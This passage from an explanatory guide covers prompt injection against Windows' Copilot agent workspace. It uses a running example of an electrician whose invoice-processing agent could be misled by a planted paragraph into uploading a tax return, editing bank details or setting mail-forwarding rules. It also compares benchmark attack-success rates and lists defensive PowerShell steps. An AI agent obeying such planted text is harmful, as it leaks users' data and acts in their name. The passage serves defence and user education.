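PromptArmor seems to have counted each of the five runs separately. Its percentages would fit 210 runs per model, in which case Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% is only five successful attacks. The margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are about four percentage points each, so the benchmark doesn't show which of the two is safer. The gap between either of them and Kimi K3.1 Pro is far too large to be due to chance.

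The choice of test can affect the result as much as the choice of model. Claude Opus 5 scored 0% in Anthropic's browser test and 2.0% in Gray Swan's, but 10.0% in PromptArmor's. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.77% in OpenAI's tests and 33.3% in PromptArmor's. Developers benefit from low rates, while PromptArmor advertises that its benchmark produces the highest rates on leading models. A buyer should therefore compare models within one test and be wary of any single figure.

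On that basis, models have improved. GPT-6 Astra's 7.6% is less than a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the same benchmark, and OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also describes the newer model as significantly more robust. Still, The Decoder notes that OpenAI has admitted developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

A score of 0% does not prove immunity either. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, and attackers don't pick their wording at random. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

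**Repeated attempts** help the attacker, but less than they would if each attempt had an independent chance of success. If every attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance, 25 attempts would succeed at least once 99% of the time. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some attacks evidently keep failing no matter how often they are repeated. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate by only about a quarter.

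The electrician would probably notice 200 strange invoices, but an attacker can make the first 199 attempts on their own copy of the agent and send only the version that works. They can also send the same invoice to many businesses. If 10,000 businesses gave it to agents that failed 2.4% of the time, about 240 attacks would succeed.

None of these tests measured Copilot Actions in the Windows agent workspace, so the electrician can't look up a success rate for the agent they use. That rate may also change whenever Microsoft changes the model behind the agent.

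### The criticism of late 2025

When the workspace reached Windows Insiders in November 2025, Microsoft warned that planted text could lead to stolen data or installed malware. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature* reported Microsoft's advice that only people who understood the security implications should turn the feature on. Critics objected that Microsoft had identified a serious danger and left users to judge it.

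Shankar Krishnan, a co-founder of PromptArmor, made the most specific complaint. *New Agent Workspace feature comes with security warning from Microsoft*, spatwei's Slashdot submission carrying SC Media's report, quotes Krishnan as saying that access to files and apps increases both the data an attacker can steal and the places they can plant instructions. Krishnan also said that Microsoft offered "very little meaningful recommendations for customers". PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such warnings, but the complaint was fair because Microsoft's support article told people to understand the risks without suggesting, for instance, that they keep strangers' documents away from an agent that can open the user's tax returns.

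Others doubted the safeguards. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Sparks Security Fight Over AI Agents* quotes the gaming site Rock Paper Shotgun, which called them "token" and argued that the only safe option was not to use the features. The site It's FOSS pointed out that users were still giving their files to a system that Microsoft itself said could hallucinate.

Microsoft's warning requires users to make a judgement without the information they need. Many people approve prompts out of habit, but even a careful reading of the consent dialog would not reveal this attack. If the electrician reads and understands every word, the right choice for this job is still to let Copilot use the known folders. The dialog cannot show that the twenty-third invoice contains a hidden paragraph, because the agent has not opened that invoice yet.

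Microsoft had several replies to such criticism, and they differ in how much they help:

- **The feature is off by default.** This protects everyone who leaves it off, but does nothing for the electrician once they have turned it on.
- **The agent has limited privileges.** The planted text cannot make the agent open the browser's saved passwords or change settings for the whole PC. It can still misuse the known folders if the electrician has shared them.
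- **Users give consent.** Refusing access to the folders would prevent the theft of the tax return. Approving access also approves it for any instruction the agent later picks up.
- **Copilot may ask before sensitive actions.** This could stop the upload, but the model that has to recognize the danger may be the one that the planted text has already misled.

Defender could add a check that does not depend on the agent, as it already does for some coding agents on company PCs. But Microsoft does not appear to have documented that Defender detects planted instructions in the agent workspace, so the electrician should not rely on it.

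People who never use an agent avoid the risk, as Rock Paper Shotgun points out. The same reasoning would rule out email attachments, which most businesses accept because they can limit the harm. Microsoft left users to do most of the work of limiting harm from the agent workspace.

### Harm through online accounts

The attacks so far have involved files on the PC. Windows can limit what the agent changes there, and the electrician can restore a damaged file from a backup. Neither protection extends to an online service where the agent has signed in.

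An online accounting service keeps the electrician's records on the provider's servers. If the electrician signs the agent in and it edits a supplier's bank details, the service checks whether the login may edit them. Access control lists on the electrician's PC don't apply, and the service attributes the change to the electrician. An agent account with no access to the Documents folder could therefore still alter five years of online records.

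A signed-in mailbox is riskier still. An attacker could use planted text to instruct the agent to send fake invoices to the electrician's customers or search old messages for passwords. The attacker could also tell it to request password resets for other services and use the emailed links to get into those accounts.

Some of this harm continues after the agent finishes its job. If the agent creates a rule that forwards incoming mail to an attacker, the mail service stores the rule, so it would remain even if the user closed the agent's session, deleted the agent's account or reinstalled Windows.

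Even if nobody signs the agent account in to anything, an AI assistant may have its own connections to online services that do not depend on the workspace's browser. In August 2026, Microsoft patched a flaw that could have let an attacker take data from online accounts connected to Copilot. Varonis, which described the flaw in *CoSnitch* (2026), had seen no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

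Many accounting services let a business add a second user who can view invoices but not edit bank details, and the agent could log in as that user. Banks often require approval on a phone before a new payment. This helps if the electrician checks the recipient's details there and the agent has no access to the phone or its messages.

### Reducing the loss

The electrician cannot make the model immune to attack, but they can limit the damage in advance, most simply by sharing fewer files. If the staging folder held only the 40 invoices and the spreadsheet, the agent would find no tax return to upload. It could still leak those 41 files, which may include suppliers' bank details and the electrician's home address.

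Separating documents by sender also helps. If 37 of the invoices come from regular suppliers and three from strangers, the electrician could give the agent the 37 and handle the other three by hand in a few minutes. An attacker who has taken over a regular supplier's mailbox could still send a planted invoice from it.

**Copies in place of originals** protect against deletion and unwanted changes, but not against leaks. An altered file can also do harm once the electrician moves it back to Documents. Renaming a PDF doesn't change its contents, so the electrician can check for tampering by comparing the files' hashes. If the originals in Downloads all have names beginning with "scan", these PowerShell commands make the comparison:

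```
$before = Get-ChildItem C:\Users\Electrician\Downloads\scan*.pdf |
  Get-FileHash
$after = Get-ChildItem C:\Users\Electrician\InvoiceStaging -Recurse `
  -Filter *.pdf | Get-FileHash
Compare-Object $before.Hash $after.Hash
```

If the commands print nothing, the contents of the invoices match. The commands can't be used to check the spreadsheet, because the agent was supposed to change it. The electrician should compare the spreadsheet's amounts with the original invoices, and confirm any new bank details by calling the supplier on a number they already have.

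**Cutting off the network** prevents uploads, but an agent that uses a cloud model needs a connection to work. A developer can avoid this problem by running only the generated script without a network, as in the invoice app described earlier. A user of the agent workspace could try a firewall rule that applies only to the agent's account, entered in PowerShell as an administrator:

```
New-NetFirewallRule -DisplayName "Block agent account" `
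  -Direction Outbound -Action Block `
  -LocalUser "D:(A;;CC;;;AGENT-SID)"
```

The electrician would replace `AGENT-SID` with the agent account's identifier, which the command `Get-LocalUser | Select-Object Name, SID` displays. The rule should stop a browser on the agent's desktop from uploading a file. It may also stop the agent from working, depending on which account Copilot uses to contact its model. Microsoft has not documented this arrangement. If Windows creates a new account for the next job, the electrician will have to update the rule with the new identifier.

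Allowing only approved websites is less strict but leaves gaps. If an approved site accepts uploads from anyone, the attacker can open an account there and have the agent send the files to it. Even an agent that can only open web pages can leak data, for example by including a bank account number in the address it requests.

Leaving the agent signed out of online accounts keeps it from sending email or changing records in the electrician's name. The electrician then has to email the finished spreadsheet to the accountant, which takes a minute. The agent can still upload files to any website that doesn't require a login. Before a job, the electrician should also disconnect any online services that Copilot doesn't need, since signing out in the workspace's browser may not disconnect them.

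**Backups** can restore files that the agent deleted or overwrote, provided the agent could not reach the backup too. An external drive is safest unplugged while the agent works. The backup also has to keep old versions until someone notices the error. If it keeps them for 30 days and the accountant finds a false amount after 75, the correct spreadsheet may be gone.

Restoring a backup cannot make leaked information secret again. If the electrician suspects that planted text has misled the agent, they should close the Copilot conversation and disconnect the PC from the internet. From another device, they can then change the password of any account the agent used, sign out of the account's other sessions and look for unfamiliar forwarding rules. They should keep the invoice as evidence, but not ask the same agent to examine it.
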